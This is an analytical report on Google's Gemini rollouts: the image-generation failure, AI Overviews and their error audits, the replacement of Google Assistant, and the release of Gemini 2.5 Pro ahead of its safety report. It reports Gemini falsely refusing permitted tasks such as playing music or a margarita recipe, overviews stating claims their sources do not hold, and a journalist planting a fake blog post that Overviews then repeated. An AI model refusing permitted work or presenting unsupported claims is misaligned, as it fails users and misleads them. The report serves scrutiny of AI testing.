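A tester could have found the first fault by asking for images of a few historical figures. In early March, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had come back to work on AI, said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). He prefaced this with "I think" and was answering questions informally at AGI House, a meeting place for AI developers near San Francisco, so the remark was not an official finding. It was still an unusually direct admission from someone so senior.

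Brin also defended Google, saying that any AI model will show strange corner cases if people attack it hard enough, according to the transcript in Ben's Bites' *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI*. That is true, but requests for images of popes and wartime soldiers are ordinary.

The image generator went through several internal reviews, but Google did not test all the ways it could go wrong, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024). No company could do that, so this criticism is weak by itself. Yash Sheth, a former Google engineer, gave NPR a more useful account. He said Google studies its products at length before release, but the testers are Google's own staff, who live in "the same bubble". Longer testing by the same people might have missed the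 same requests.

These accounts concern how widely Google tested the feature. None gives the length of the tests or mentions a deadline that cut them short. Google released the feature one week before it renamed the chatbot and released Ultra, so a crowded February schedule could have rushed it, but that is a guess.

### The image feature and the shared model

Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Search, Google's underlying models and its other products. This is largely true of the pictures. The Gemini Pro model that developers had been using since December could only produce text, so it could not have drawn the soldiers. The fault lay in what Google had added for one product, so a review of Gemini Pro alone would not have found it. The separation also limited the damage, because Google could switch off pictures of people in the app without affecting its text chat or its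 cloud customers.

The source of the problems in the chatbot's text answers is less clear. In a memo to staff on 27 February, printed in full in The Star's *Google CEO blasts ‘unacceptable’ Gemini image generation failure* (2024), Pichai apologised for "problematic text and image responses". Brin said Google did not know why its text model "leans left in many cases", that nobody had intended it, and that rival models would do the same under close testing. The cause could have been the training that all versions of Gemini Pro shared, the extra tuning for the chatbot, or the chatbot's instructions. If it was the shared training, other products built on the same model could have inherited the problem, and Raghavan's separation would not apply to them.

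### What Google promised, and the return of people

Raghavan promised that Google would significantly improve the feature and put it through "extensive testing" before turning it back on. Pichai's memo also committed the company to structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes, stronger evaluations and more red-teaming. Neither executive set a minimum testing period or promised to publish the test results. When Pichai reorganised the AI teams that April, he said some responsibility teams had joined the central Trust and Safety group, which was spending more on AI testing.

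In early March, Brin said that Gemini should already be at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered. Such a score can rise quickly because the team knows which requests failed. It is a poor guide to how the feature will handle requests nobody anticipated, and the trouble began with requests of that kind.

Hassabis had said on 26 February that pictures of people could return within a few weeks, but Google did not begin to restore them until 28 August 2024. It used a newer image model, Imagen 3, and at first offered the feature only to paying subscribers who used English. It continued to bar photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children. Image generation in the app has since moved to Gemini's own image models, the Nano Banana line, which Google also sells to developers and businesses, so a fault in how these models draw people could now affect their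 products too.

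## AI Overviews in Google Search, launched in May 2024

On 14 May 2024, Google began rolling out AI Overviews, short summaries generated by a Gemini model and shown above the ordinary search links, to everyone in the United States. The launch came less than three months after Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate images of people. In *Generative AI in Search*, Google's head of Search, Elizabeth Reid (2024), expected hundreds of millions of people to have access within days and more than a billion by the end of the year.

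### A year as an opt-in experiment

Google had already tested the feature for a year as the Search Generative Experience (SGE). Access opened on 25 May 2023 to Americans who had signed up to Search Labs, a programme for early experiments, according to *3 new ways generative AI can help you search* (Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary, 2023). Google explained in *Supercharging Search with generative AI* that it limited the kinds of query that produced an answer, and *An overview of SGE* (Google, 2023) had a chapter on known limitations. Google extended access to India and Japan on 30 August (Budaraju, 2023, *Bringing generative AI in Search to more people around the world*) and later to American teenagers.

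Reid wrote that people had used the summaries billions of times by launch day. Much of that use did not test the launch model, because SGE had begun on older models and the American launch used a new, customised Gemini model. Google did not disclose how long volunteers had used the new model, which Gemini version it was based on, or whether any other product used it. Summaries also seemed to appear less often after the launch than during the experiment, according to 9to5Google (2024).

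Reid's launch post did not describe any safety tests. Google described its tests briefly about two weeks later, after the first public errors, and at greater length in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), dated ten months after the launch.

### How Google builds an overview, and where errors enter

Google's software is meant to show an AI Overview only when a summary adds something to the ordinary results and Google has high confidence in its quality. Google also tries to keep overviews away from dangerous topics and fast-changing news.

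When Google Search generates an AI Overview, a model first writes several related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. Google's ordinary ranking systems fetch pages for these searches. A customised Gemini model then writes a summary of these pages with links to supporting ones. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* reports that a Google representative described the result in May 2026 as a normal search with a few extra queries and a separate AI system on top.

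An overview can go wrong at each step. The software may answer a question it should not, the ranking systems may find only bad pages because no good ones exist, or Gemini may misread a good page. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, gives an example of misreading, in which a user asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview linked to the organisation's own site, which listed Ma as an inductee, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

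The model may also add a statement that none of the pages contains. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the linked pages contained that advice. Such a statement may be right or wrong, but readers cannot check it by following the links.

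### Glue, rocks and a dozen fixes

Within days of the launch, people were sharing overviews that recommended eating rocks and using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Reid explained both at the end of May in the post *AI Overviews*, which is still Google's fullest account of the episode.

Before the screenshots spread, almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat or written seriously about the question. Reid called this a "data void". One of the few pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. The overview repeated it accurately, so comparing the answer with its source would not have caught the error. The glue advice came from a joke on a discussion forum. In a small number of other cases, Reid wrote, the model had misunderstood the language on a page. Reid also warned that many of the screenshots were fake, including supposed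 advice on smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes in about two weeks. Reid listed these:

- better detection of nonsensical questions, and less use of satire and humour;
- less use of forum posts and other user-written material where it could mislead;
- fewer overviews on questions where they had not proved helpful;
- tighter rules on when to answer health questions.

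All of these changes concern when to answer or which pages to use. None alters Gemini's training, which helps explain why Google could make them so quickly. As with the image generator, the company could fix much of the problem in the software around the model.

The programmer Simon Willison, in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search* (2024), attributed the errors to gullibility, which he called a basic trait of all language models. On this view, better page selection hides the weakness without fixing it, and any product that feeds web pages to Gemini has the same problem. A later test described in the Times article gave this view some support. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship and put himself at the top of the rankings. A day later, Google named him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited the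 invented victory. A Google spokesperson replied that its spam protections block the overwhelming majority of such material and that most of these examples were searches people would not actually do. This was nearly two years after Google had said it was limiting overviews in data voids.

In Google's defence, Reid said Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a single web page, but gave no rate for either. Reid also said Google had found content that broke its policies in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the count might not include a summary with the wrong date or the wrong drug interval.

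### Would a longer test have caught them?

Reid wrote that Google had tested the feature "extensively", with red-teaming, samples of typical queries and trials on a proportion of search traffic, but that nothing was quite like having millions of people try many new searches. Since people had already used the feature billions of times in the experiment, the novelty of their searches better explains what the tests missed than the number of people alone.

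Suppose, for illustration, that one search in 10 million falls into a void like the one about rocks. A random sample of 100,000 typical searches would have about a 1% chance of including such a search, and doubling the sample would raise the chance to only 2%. A longer test of the same kind would therefore probably have missed the void about rocks. A billion searches would include about a hundred such searches.

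Testers who knew that overviews rely on web pages could have found these errors in days by turning headlines from satirical websites into questions, or by searching for advice that exists mainly as forum jokes. The red team may have tried something like this, but Google has not published what the team tested.

A slower rollout would also have helped Google handle searches that seemed designed to produce mistakes. Reid noticed new, nonsensical searches of this kind, which came because the launch got so much attention. A quiet test does not attract them, but a public release to 1% of Americans would have attracted some. The screenshots would have been just as embarrassing, but far fewer people would have read the bad answers, and Google could have made its dozen changes before expanding. Instead, it went from volunteers to hundreds of millions of people in a week.

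No public evidence shows that the I/O date cut testing short. Google could have announced the feature at I/O and still expanded it over several months, as it had done with the experiment. It later reduced how often overviews appeared. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* doubted that this reflected much concern for websites and argued that Google would slow down or reverse only when doing so benefited Google.

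### Which Gemini version wrote the answers

Google has been vague about which models AI Overviews uses. In its March 2025 explainer, it named Gemini 2.0 as the basis of AI Mode but described the model behind AI Overviews only as "a customized Gemini model".

| Date | Model in AI Overviews | Lag behind that model's first release |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Customised Gemini, version not disclosed | Just over five months at most, counting from Gemini 1.0 |
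| By October 2025 | Gemini 2, for the most complex questions | Ten months at most, counting from Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 |
| About 20 January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, for some complex questions in English from paying subscribers | About nine weeks |
| 27 January 2026 | Gemini 3, as the default worldwide | Ten weeks |

The October 2025 entry comes from the Times article, which did not specify whether "Gemini 2" meant version 2.0 or 2.5. The lag may have been much shorter than ten months, because the article reports which model was running during a test, not when Google installed it.

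The dates for Gemini 3 are firmer. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released it on 18 November 2025 and made it available to paying subscribers in AI Mode the same day. AI Overviews first used Gemini 3 through a router, software that sends only the hardest questions to the stronger model. Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* dates the router to the November debut, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally* (2026) reports that Google announced the use of Gemini 3 Pro on complex queries only a week before Gemini 3 became the default. Google may have announced the plan in November and carried it out in January. PPC Land (2026) quoted Robby Stein, a vice president for Search, announcing on 27 January 2026 that Gemini 3 was now the default worldwide. This is the last well-documented change of model in AI Overviews.

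AI Overviews had 2 billion monthly users in November 2025, so either the cost of running a larger model or the number of people a mistake would reach could explain the ten weeks. Google did not disclose how much of that time it spent on testing.

### Error rates before and after Gemini 3

The change of model let outsiders compare two Gemini versions in one product. At the Times's request, the AI start-up Oumi put 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions written by OpenAI, to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Overviews answered 85% correctly in October with Gemini 2 and 91% in February with Gemini 3. However, the Times reported that the share of correct answers containing something their linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

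Oumi's own write-up makes this comparison look less solid. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) bases the 37% and 56% on only 158 questions for which Oumi could compare the two models directly, and gives them as shares of all answers, right and wrong. As shares of correct answers alone, they are about 42% and 60%. Wrong answers in this group fell from about 17 to about 9, a difference that could easily be chance. Fully supported answers fell from about 82 to about 60, which is less likely to be chance. In the larger set of 1,609 Gemini 3 answers that Oumi could examine in detail, 39% were both correct and fully supported.

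Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replied that Gemini's score on Google's own corrected version of the test is within about three points of its score on the original. This answers the objection about errors but not the one about ordinary searches. Oumi also sells AI tools, and it used its own model to judge whether the pages supported the answers, with people checking a small sample.

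The Times used the 91% figure to estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year come to about 570 million an hour, and 9% of those is about 51 million. But this assumes that every search produces an overview and that ordinary questions are as hard as SimpleQA's. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found overviews on only 13.7% of popular searches. At that rate, the rough estimate falls to about 7 million an hour, and it would fall further if ordinary questions are easier.

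To avoid artificial questions, Xu and colleagues used searches that were trending in the United States. They ran 55,393 of them between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. Overviews appeared on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. An AI model then split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the linked pages. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 of its verdicts.

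The linked pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in the overviews. Most of these, 7.0% of the total, did not appear in the pages. The pages contradicted another 2.7% and disagreed with one another on 1.4%. An average overview contained about 13 claims, one or two of which a reader could not confirm from the links. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the claims were true, and half of their searches were about sport, where mistakes are usually harmless.

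Oumi found that a third of claims lacked support, three times the rate Xu and colleagues reported. Part of the gap arises because Oumi compared each claim only with the passage that Google's link pointed to, whereas Xu and colleagues used the whole page. A claim supported further down the page would therefore fail Oumi's test but pass theirs. Their figure better indicates whether a patient reader could verify an overview, while Oumi's is closer to what a hurried reader would find.

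Google warns on its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that the feature "can and will make mistakes". Such a warning may not protect Google from liability. In June 2026 a German court held the company liable for false answers in AI Overviews, according to *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026).

### Health answers

Google says it holds health questions to a higher standard than most, but in January 2026 it removed some health overviews after an investigation by The Guardian, according to Observatorio Global's *Google removes some of its AI summaries*. The company defended the system as a whole and said its clinicians assessed disputed cases. The Guardian then found that health warnings did not appear when users first saw medical advice. They came below the overview, in smaller and lighter type, and Google did not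 deny this, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*.

Academic audits found similar weaknesses in larger samples. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. When an overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. Some of the differences may have been harmless, and the inconsistency rate doesn't show which feature was wrong. But it weakens the reassurance in Reid's comparison, since two features can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person conflicting advice.

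In the most detailed health study, Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University sent Google 3,611 questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a benchmark for which physicians listed what a good answer should include and avoid. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers against the physicians' lists, and the researchers checked that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

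The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for omissions. The physicians had named at least one specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22.2% of those overviews made such a claim. That is about 460 overviews, or 13% of all those graded. One claim to avoid was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. Overviews did much better in emergencies, where 94.9% told people to seek care with the right urgency.

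Overviews were also poorly sourced. After correcting for their software's strictness, the researchers estimated that linked pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Overviews had no links at all on 6.4% of low-risk questions and 17.6% of high-risk ones.

These rates probably overstate what a typical user encounters. The questions had a median length of 31 words, far longer than most searches, and HealthBench was designed for chatbots, whose longer answers have more room to earn points. Repeating the analysis on shorter questions did not change the main conclusions, though fewer overviews lacked links. Google could fairly repeat that these are not ordinary searches, but it also encourages people to ask longer, more complex questions.

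An average error rate is also a poor guide to the risks for children. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, ran more than 2,600 searches on child accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter on. In July 2026 it rated AI Overviews and AI Mode an "Unacceptable Risk", citing inaccurate answers, poor handling of mental health crises and instructions for making deepfakes, according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026). Google disputed the findings. The rating does not separate AI Overviews from AI Mode.

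All of these studies count bad answers, not people who came to harm. Menczer (2026) argued in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that outsiders cannot count them, because no record of such harm exists outside the company and users have no channel for reporting it. Google has far more of the relevant data, such as complaints and logs of repeated searches, but even Google would not usually learn what a patient did next.

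Agnoli and colleagues also found that overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest, and that those without links scored about as well as those with them. One explanation is that Gemini answers largely from its training and Google's software finds matching links afterwards. The study could not distinguish this from other explanations, such as outdated web pages. If this explanation is right, retrieval safeguards protect Search less than Google's description of the system implies, and a gap in Gemini's medical knowledge could appear directly in the overviews.

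## Gemini as the replacement for Google Assistant on Android

Google began to replace Google Assistant, the voice helper it launched in 2016, with Gemini. People used Assistant to set timers, place calls, play music and control lights and locks, and they expected these jobs to work every time. Failures in these jobs, such as lights that stay off, are obvious at once, unlike mistakes in an AI Overview, which a reader may never notice.

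### Why a fixed command is hard for a language model

Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called older voice assistants "template matchers" in The Verge's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025). The software listens for a keyword followed by one to three more words, such as a station name after "play radio". Because a phrase either fits a template or doesn't, one that worked once will generally work again.

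A language model has no such templates. It has to work out what the user wants and then write a function call, a short piece of structured text that tells ordinary software to, for example, set an alarm for 17:00 on the bedroom speaker. It can misread the request, put the wrong time or device in the call, or wrongly conclude that it can't do the task. It also chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different calls on different days. Anish Kattukaran, head of product at Google Home and Nest, acknowledged in The Verge's *Google says its confusing Gemini Home rollout is going just great* that language models are "not so good at doing the same thing over and over again".

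Engineers can remove most of the randomness by making the model always pick its most probable next word. Riedl pointed out that the same model would then be worse at conversation and bedtime stories, which Google also advertises. It could still be wrong, and a small change in the user's wording could produce a different call.

Suppose a household gives 20 commands a day. If the model gets 99% of them right, one fails every five days on average. At 99.9%, one fails about every seven weeks. If a person asks for four actions in one sentence and each has a 99% chance of working, at least one action will fail in about one such request in 25.

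Google had reasons to accept this difficulty. Assistant needed precise wording, could not plan a chain of actions that nobody had set up in advance, and had become less reliable on Google's own speakers. In Android Authority's *How Google plans to fix its smart home mess with Gemini* (2025), Kattukaran acknowledged these problems and described a choice between more "band-aid" fixes to ten-year-old technology and a new start on Gemini. Dhruv Jain, who studies smart home assistants at the University of Michigan, doubts that the new assistants will ever handle simple commands as accurately as the old ones, and questions whether their wider abilities are worth that loss.

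### From an option to a deadline

On 8 February 2024, the day it renamed Bard to Gemini, Google released a Gemini app for Android and let people choose it as their phone's assistant. For those who did, "Hey Google" opened Gemini, and they could switch back to Google Assistant. Gemini had most of Assistant's features, but full parity was "a ways off", according to Android Authority's *Google Bard is now Gemini* (2024).

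On 14 March 2025, Google set its first deadline for replacing Assistant. Marquardt (2025) announced in *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini* that most phones would lose Assistant "later this year". Marquardt wrote that millions of people had already switched and that Google had added some of the features they requested most, including music, timers and actions from the lock screen. Phones that did not meet Gemini's minimum requirements would keep Assistant.

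Around 20 December 2025, Google postponed the full replacement of Assistant to 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google delays Gemini's complete takeover of Assistant until 2026* (2025). A Google help page for drivers listed March 2026 as the end of Assistant's availability, but Google did not start removing it from phones until September. An August email, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4* (2026), gave users the date and warned that they would not be able to switch back. Li's *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (2026) described the removal as "widely rolling out" by 28 September.

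Gemini came to smart speakers and displays on a separate timetable. Google opened early access to Gemini for Home to some American users on 28 October 2025, and expected to reach everyone with a compatible device in its participating markets by early 2026. On 27 May 2026, it opened early access to all existing users in 19 countries, except those with Workspace or supervised child accounts (Google, 2026). Google set no end date for Assistant on these devices until November 2026, when it chose 2 August 2027 (Schenck, 2026, *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*).

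| Device | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Phones and tablets | Gemini has replaced Assistant on most since September; devices below the minimum requirements or in unsupported regions may keep Assistant for now |
| Watches, headphones and Android Auto (phone software shown on a car's screen) | Same change as the phone they are paired with |
| Cars with Google software built in | Assistant continued past the September cut-off |
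| Speakers and smart displays | Gemini optional, in early access; Assistant ends on 2 August 2027 |
| Televisions | Separate move to Gemini; the August email gave no end date for Assistant |

### On Google's servers and on the phone

When someone asks the Gemini app a question, the phone normally sends the request to Google's data centres, where a large model handles it. Gemini for Home also needs an internet connection. As in Search, Google can replace the model at any time and restore the old one if the new one causes problems. Google's release notes show that Gemini 3.1 had reached all early-access homes by 5 May 2026. That was at least eight weeks after Google offered Gemini 3.1 Pro to developers, though the notes do not give the size of the model used for the speakers.

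Gemini Nano runs on the phone's own chip. Google's engineers distilled the first versions from larger models and then compressed them. According to Google's 2023 technical report on Gemini, the larger of these versions had 3.25 billion parameters, each stored in four bits, for a total of about 1.6 gigabytes. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the engineers had to round every parameter. Rounding can change a model's answers, so test results for the unrounded model may not hold for the one on the phone.

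An Android service called AICore downloads Gemini Nano, updates it and lets several apps share one copy. The model can do narrow jobs offline, such as summarising a recording. However, the Gemini app cannot carry out any commands offline, whereas Assistant could carry out some, according to *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* (Simons, 2026).

A faulty version of Nano is harder to withdraw than a faulty server model because it stays on each phone until that phone downloads a replacement. Testers also have to check speed, memory use and battery drain on many different phones, whereas a server model runs on hardware Google controls. But an app developer can test against a version of Nano that will not change in the middle of a request. Google's announcements of the Assistant switch do not describe either kind of test.

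### Wrong alarms, false refusals and slow lights

The Verge reported that two weeks after early access began, Google's list of frequently asked questions included a case of Gemini setting a 5pm alarm for 5am. A template matcher would normally have copied the "pm" into the alarm. About six months later, on 5 May 2026, Google announced that it had fixed the problem of Gemini mixing up morning and afternoon.

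Google's other repairs that spring dealt with misunderstood commands and mistaken refusals. Gemini had trouble telling a new request from a follow-up, and Google had to improve its handling of background speech. Google also changed how Gemini handled commands such as "turn off all lights" for people with more than one home. Another problem was that Gemini told users it could not play music or control lights when it could. Its safeguards were also too strict for adults, and Google loosened them in May so that Gemini would give out a margarita recipe.

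Another complaint was that Gemini was slow. In April Google cut up to 1.5 seconds from the time Gemini took to control lights or plugs by streamlining how it recognised device commands, but did not explain how. One plausible approach is to process simple, familiar phrases without most of the language model's computation, which would bring back part of the old template system.

Some failures were unrelated to language. Google had to work with Apple to restore Apple Music on its speakers, and some lights and locks went offline because the link between the user's Google and manufacturer accounts had expired. In April Google gave manufacturers a web page for monitoring such connection errors.

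Problems continued after the repairs. Diaz (2026), in *Gemini acting funny?*, reported another large patch on 30 October, after a period of poor performance. In late November Google fixed two more basic faults, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes*. Gemini sometimes lost track of which lights it had just turned off, so it could not turn them back on, and it sometimes replied that nothing was playing when a user asked it to stop the music. Keverenge also found that some users liked Gemini more as it became faster. Thirteen months after its first release, Gemini for Home was still in early access.

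Android users on Reddit reported similar experiences on phones. Simons quoted several who had found Assistant more reliable than Gemini for smart home controls, automation and routines (sequences of actions triggered by a single phrase). Google promised on a help page that Gemini would understand the same commands as Assistant. Both could be true, because a model can understand a command and still fail to carry it out.

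None of this establishes a failure rate, because people who post on forums are more likely to be unhappy than the average user, and Google's release notes describe improvements almost entirely without numbers. Google also warns that it writes those notes with Gemini's help and that they may need corrections. The best reason to think the problem is real is that Amazon ran into the same trouble when it rebuilt Alexa on language models. The Verge's reviewer could not get the new Alexa to run a coffee machine reliably. This suggests that the problem comes mainly from using language models for fixed commands, and only partly from Gemini or Google's schedule.

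### Did the product's readiness set the date?

Google did not tie the end of Assistant to the release of any Gemini model. It released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 but postponed the phone switch about a month later, so a stronger model was not enough to complete the switch. Much of the remaining work lay outside the model. Kattukaran said Google had to rewrite millions of lines of code to bring Gemini to speakers, displays, cameras and doorbells up to ten years old. This suggests that Google set the date according to the state of the product and was willing to miss its own deadline for phones by eight months.

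Google's own explanation is less specific. In December 2025 it wrote that it was changing the timeline to ensure "a seamless transition", which could refer to alarms and lights, older phones, missing languages or customer support. BetaNews' *The switch from Google Assistant to Gemini will be slower than expected* (2025) raised the possibility that Google had hit unexpected problems or been too optimistic. The March 2025 announcement, the December postponement and the August 2026 email don't set an error rate for Gemini to reach, or list the functions it must have, before Assistant disappears.

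Google also went ahead on phones before Gemini could do everything Assistant did. The offline commands were still missing in September 2026. If readiness determined the date, "ready" meant good enough for most people. That may be a reasonable standard for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because waiting for every feature could mean running two assistants indefinitely. But Google has not made its standard public, so outsiders can only guess at it from the dates.

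For home speakers, Google instead set the date before the product was ready. It named 2 August 2027 more than eight months ahead, while Gemini for Home was still in early access and Google was still fixing commands as basic as turning the lights back on. Google could move this date, as it did the one for phones.

The delays did not necessarily mean more testing before release. Jain told The Verge that technology companies tend to release such assistants fairly quickly, collect data and improve them over several years, while users put up with the faults. Phone users could return to Assistant until September 2026, but according to the answers Google gave at the time, people who moved their speakers to Gemini in the early months could not. Makers of smart home devices had little warning. In its October 2025 newsletter, Google (2025) urged them to start testing their products with Gemini immediately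 because the rollout would begin that month, which left them at most four weeks before the first customers could use Gemini with their devices.

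## Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025 before its safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, eleven days after setting its first deadline for retiring Assistant. It published a short model card 22 days after the release and the full technical report 84 days after the release. Critics accused the company of breaking promises to governments, and one suspected that it had not finished testing.

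### Twelve weeks of releases and documents

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a "thinking" model, trained to reason through a problem before it answers. Kavukcuoglu (2025) introduced it in *Gemini 2.5* as an experimental version, the label Google gives to its earliest public releases. At launch, it was available to developers in AI Studio and to subscribers to the paid Gemini Advanced plan in the Gemini app. Kavukcuoglu said it would come to Vertex AI "in the coming weeks" and did not mention Search or Workspace.

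Within nine days of the release, Google opened the model to everyone who used the free Gemini app, writing on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap", according to TIME. *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, dates free access for anyone to 25 March, the day of the release. That date is consistent with access through AI Studio, where Google had not yet set a price for the model.

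| Date in 2025 | Days since release | What Google released or published |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Experimental version in AI Studio and, for paying subscribers, the Gemini app |
| By 3 April | 9 at most | Free access in the Gemini app |
| 16 April | 22 | Short model card, with few safety results |
| 28 April | 34 | Card expanded to 17 pages, with results on severe risks |
| 6 May | 42 | New checkpoint for developers |
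| 9 May | 45 | Card updated to cover the new checkpoint |
| 17 June | 84 | Full technical report |

By 16 April Google was calling the model a preview, but only the label had changed. In the May card it used a single name, "Experimental (03-25)", for the version it had earlier called the preview. Google therefore did not spend the 22 days to 16 April preparing a new version for the card to describe.

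The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), included benchmark scores, five automated comparisons with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a list of the kinds of safety test Google had run. The list included tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, but the card gave no results for them. Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, with the next to follow once the 2.5 models were generally available.

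Google released the May checkpoint "a couple of weeks early", before its I/O conference, because developers had responded well to the model, according to Kilpatrick's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025). The updated model card followed three days later. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, and by then Google listed the model without a preview label.

### What Google tested before release

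On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests. Doshi said Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental, and would publish one when the model was ready for production. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) included the spokesperson's statement on 9 April, when there was still no model card.

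A model's builders run development evaluations during and after training. Staff outside the development team run assurance evaluations and keep the questions secret so that nobody can train the model to pass them. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council considers the assurance results when deciding whether to release a model. The spokesperson did not mention tests for severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyber attacks, but used the word "including", so the list may have been incomplete.

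Google's documents are less clear about those tests. In the April card, Google wrote that it had run a range of evaluations, including the frontier safety tests, "prior to release". But the card was for the preview, so "release" could mean the preview rather than the experimental version of 25 March. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) omits "prior to release" from that sentence, which may be ordinary editing.

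In the same update, Google explained that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical capability level. Google assumes that if a model stays under the lower alert threshold, no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level above it. By this logic, Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro based on tests of its predecessor and test the new model at the next regular interval.

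This assumes models improve gradually, but Google also planned to test after any exceptional jump in ability. Kavukcuoglu's launch post described Gemini 2.5's coding performance as "a big leap over 2.0". Google's safety staff may not have considered the leap exceptional by their own measures. But coding skill is closely related to hacking skill, and the new model came nearest to a critical level in hacking.

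In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level. The March checkpoint solved 21 of 48 challenges on a new benchmark of hacking skills, including four of the 12 hardest. The assumption of gradual progress held for this model, but the safety margin had shrunk. Google thought a revision within months might reach the critical level, so it planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards.

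Google applied the same reasoning to the May checkpoint. It repeated only part of the cyber tests, on which the new version solved 22 of the 48 challenges, and it checked child safety again. For biological, chemical and nuclear risks, AI research and deception, it relied on the March results. This took less testing and was reasonable for a modest update. It is unclear from the card whether the repeated tests were complete by 6 May, when developers got the new version, or only by 9 May, when Google published them. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the July edition of the technical report, gives a total of 27 challenges solved for versions up to 5 June.

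### Unfinished tests or withheld results

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager". He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety testing before the release and still had not done so, or had finished but now had a policy of withholding the results until it released a model to all its users. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported both explanations on 17 April, along with a Google spokesperson's reply that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate".

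Google's stated practice supports the idea that it withheld results. Doshi had said the card would come at the end of the experimental stage, and it did appear when the model was labelled a preview. But the policy cannot have been exactly what Bankston imagined, because free users of the app had the model about two weeks before the card came out. The policy also doesn't explain why the frontier results came 12 days after the first card. If Google had those results on 16 April, it could have included them, unless it was still writing them up or checking whether publishing them would help attackers.

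Some of the testing came after the release. Google told TIME in August that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after 25 March. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers but did not say when they tested the model. The institute's late access does not show that Google's own tests were unfinished at release.

Four kinds of record would settle the matter:

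- a log of when each test began and ended, and on which checkpoint;
- the date on which the Responsibility and Safety Council approved the release, with a list of the results it had seen;
- a written policy on when to publish results, dated before 25 March;
- the dates on which each outside tester had access.

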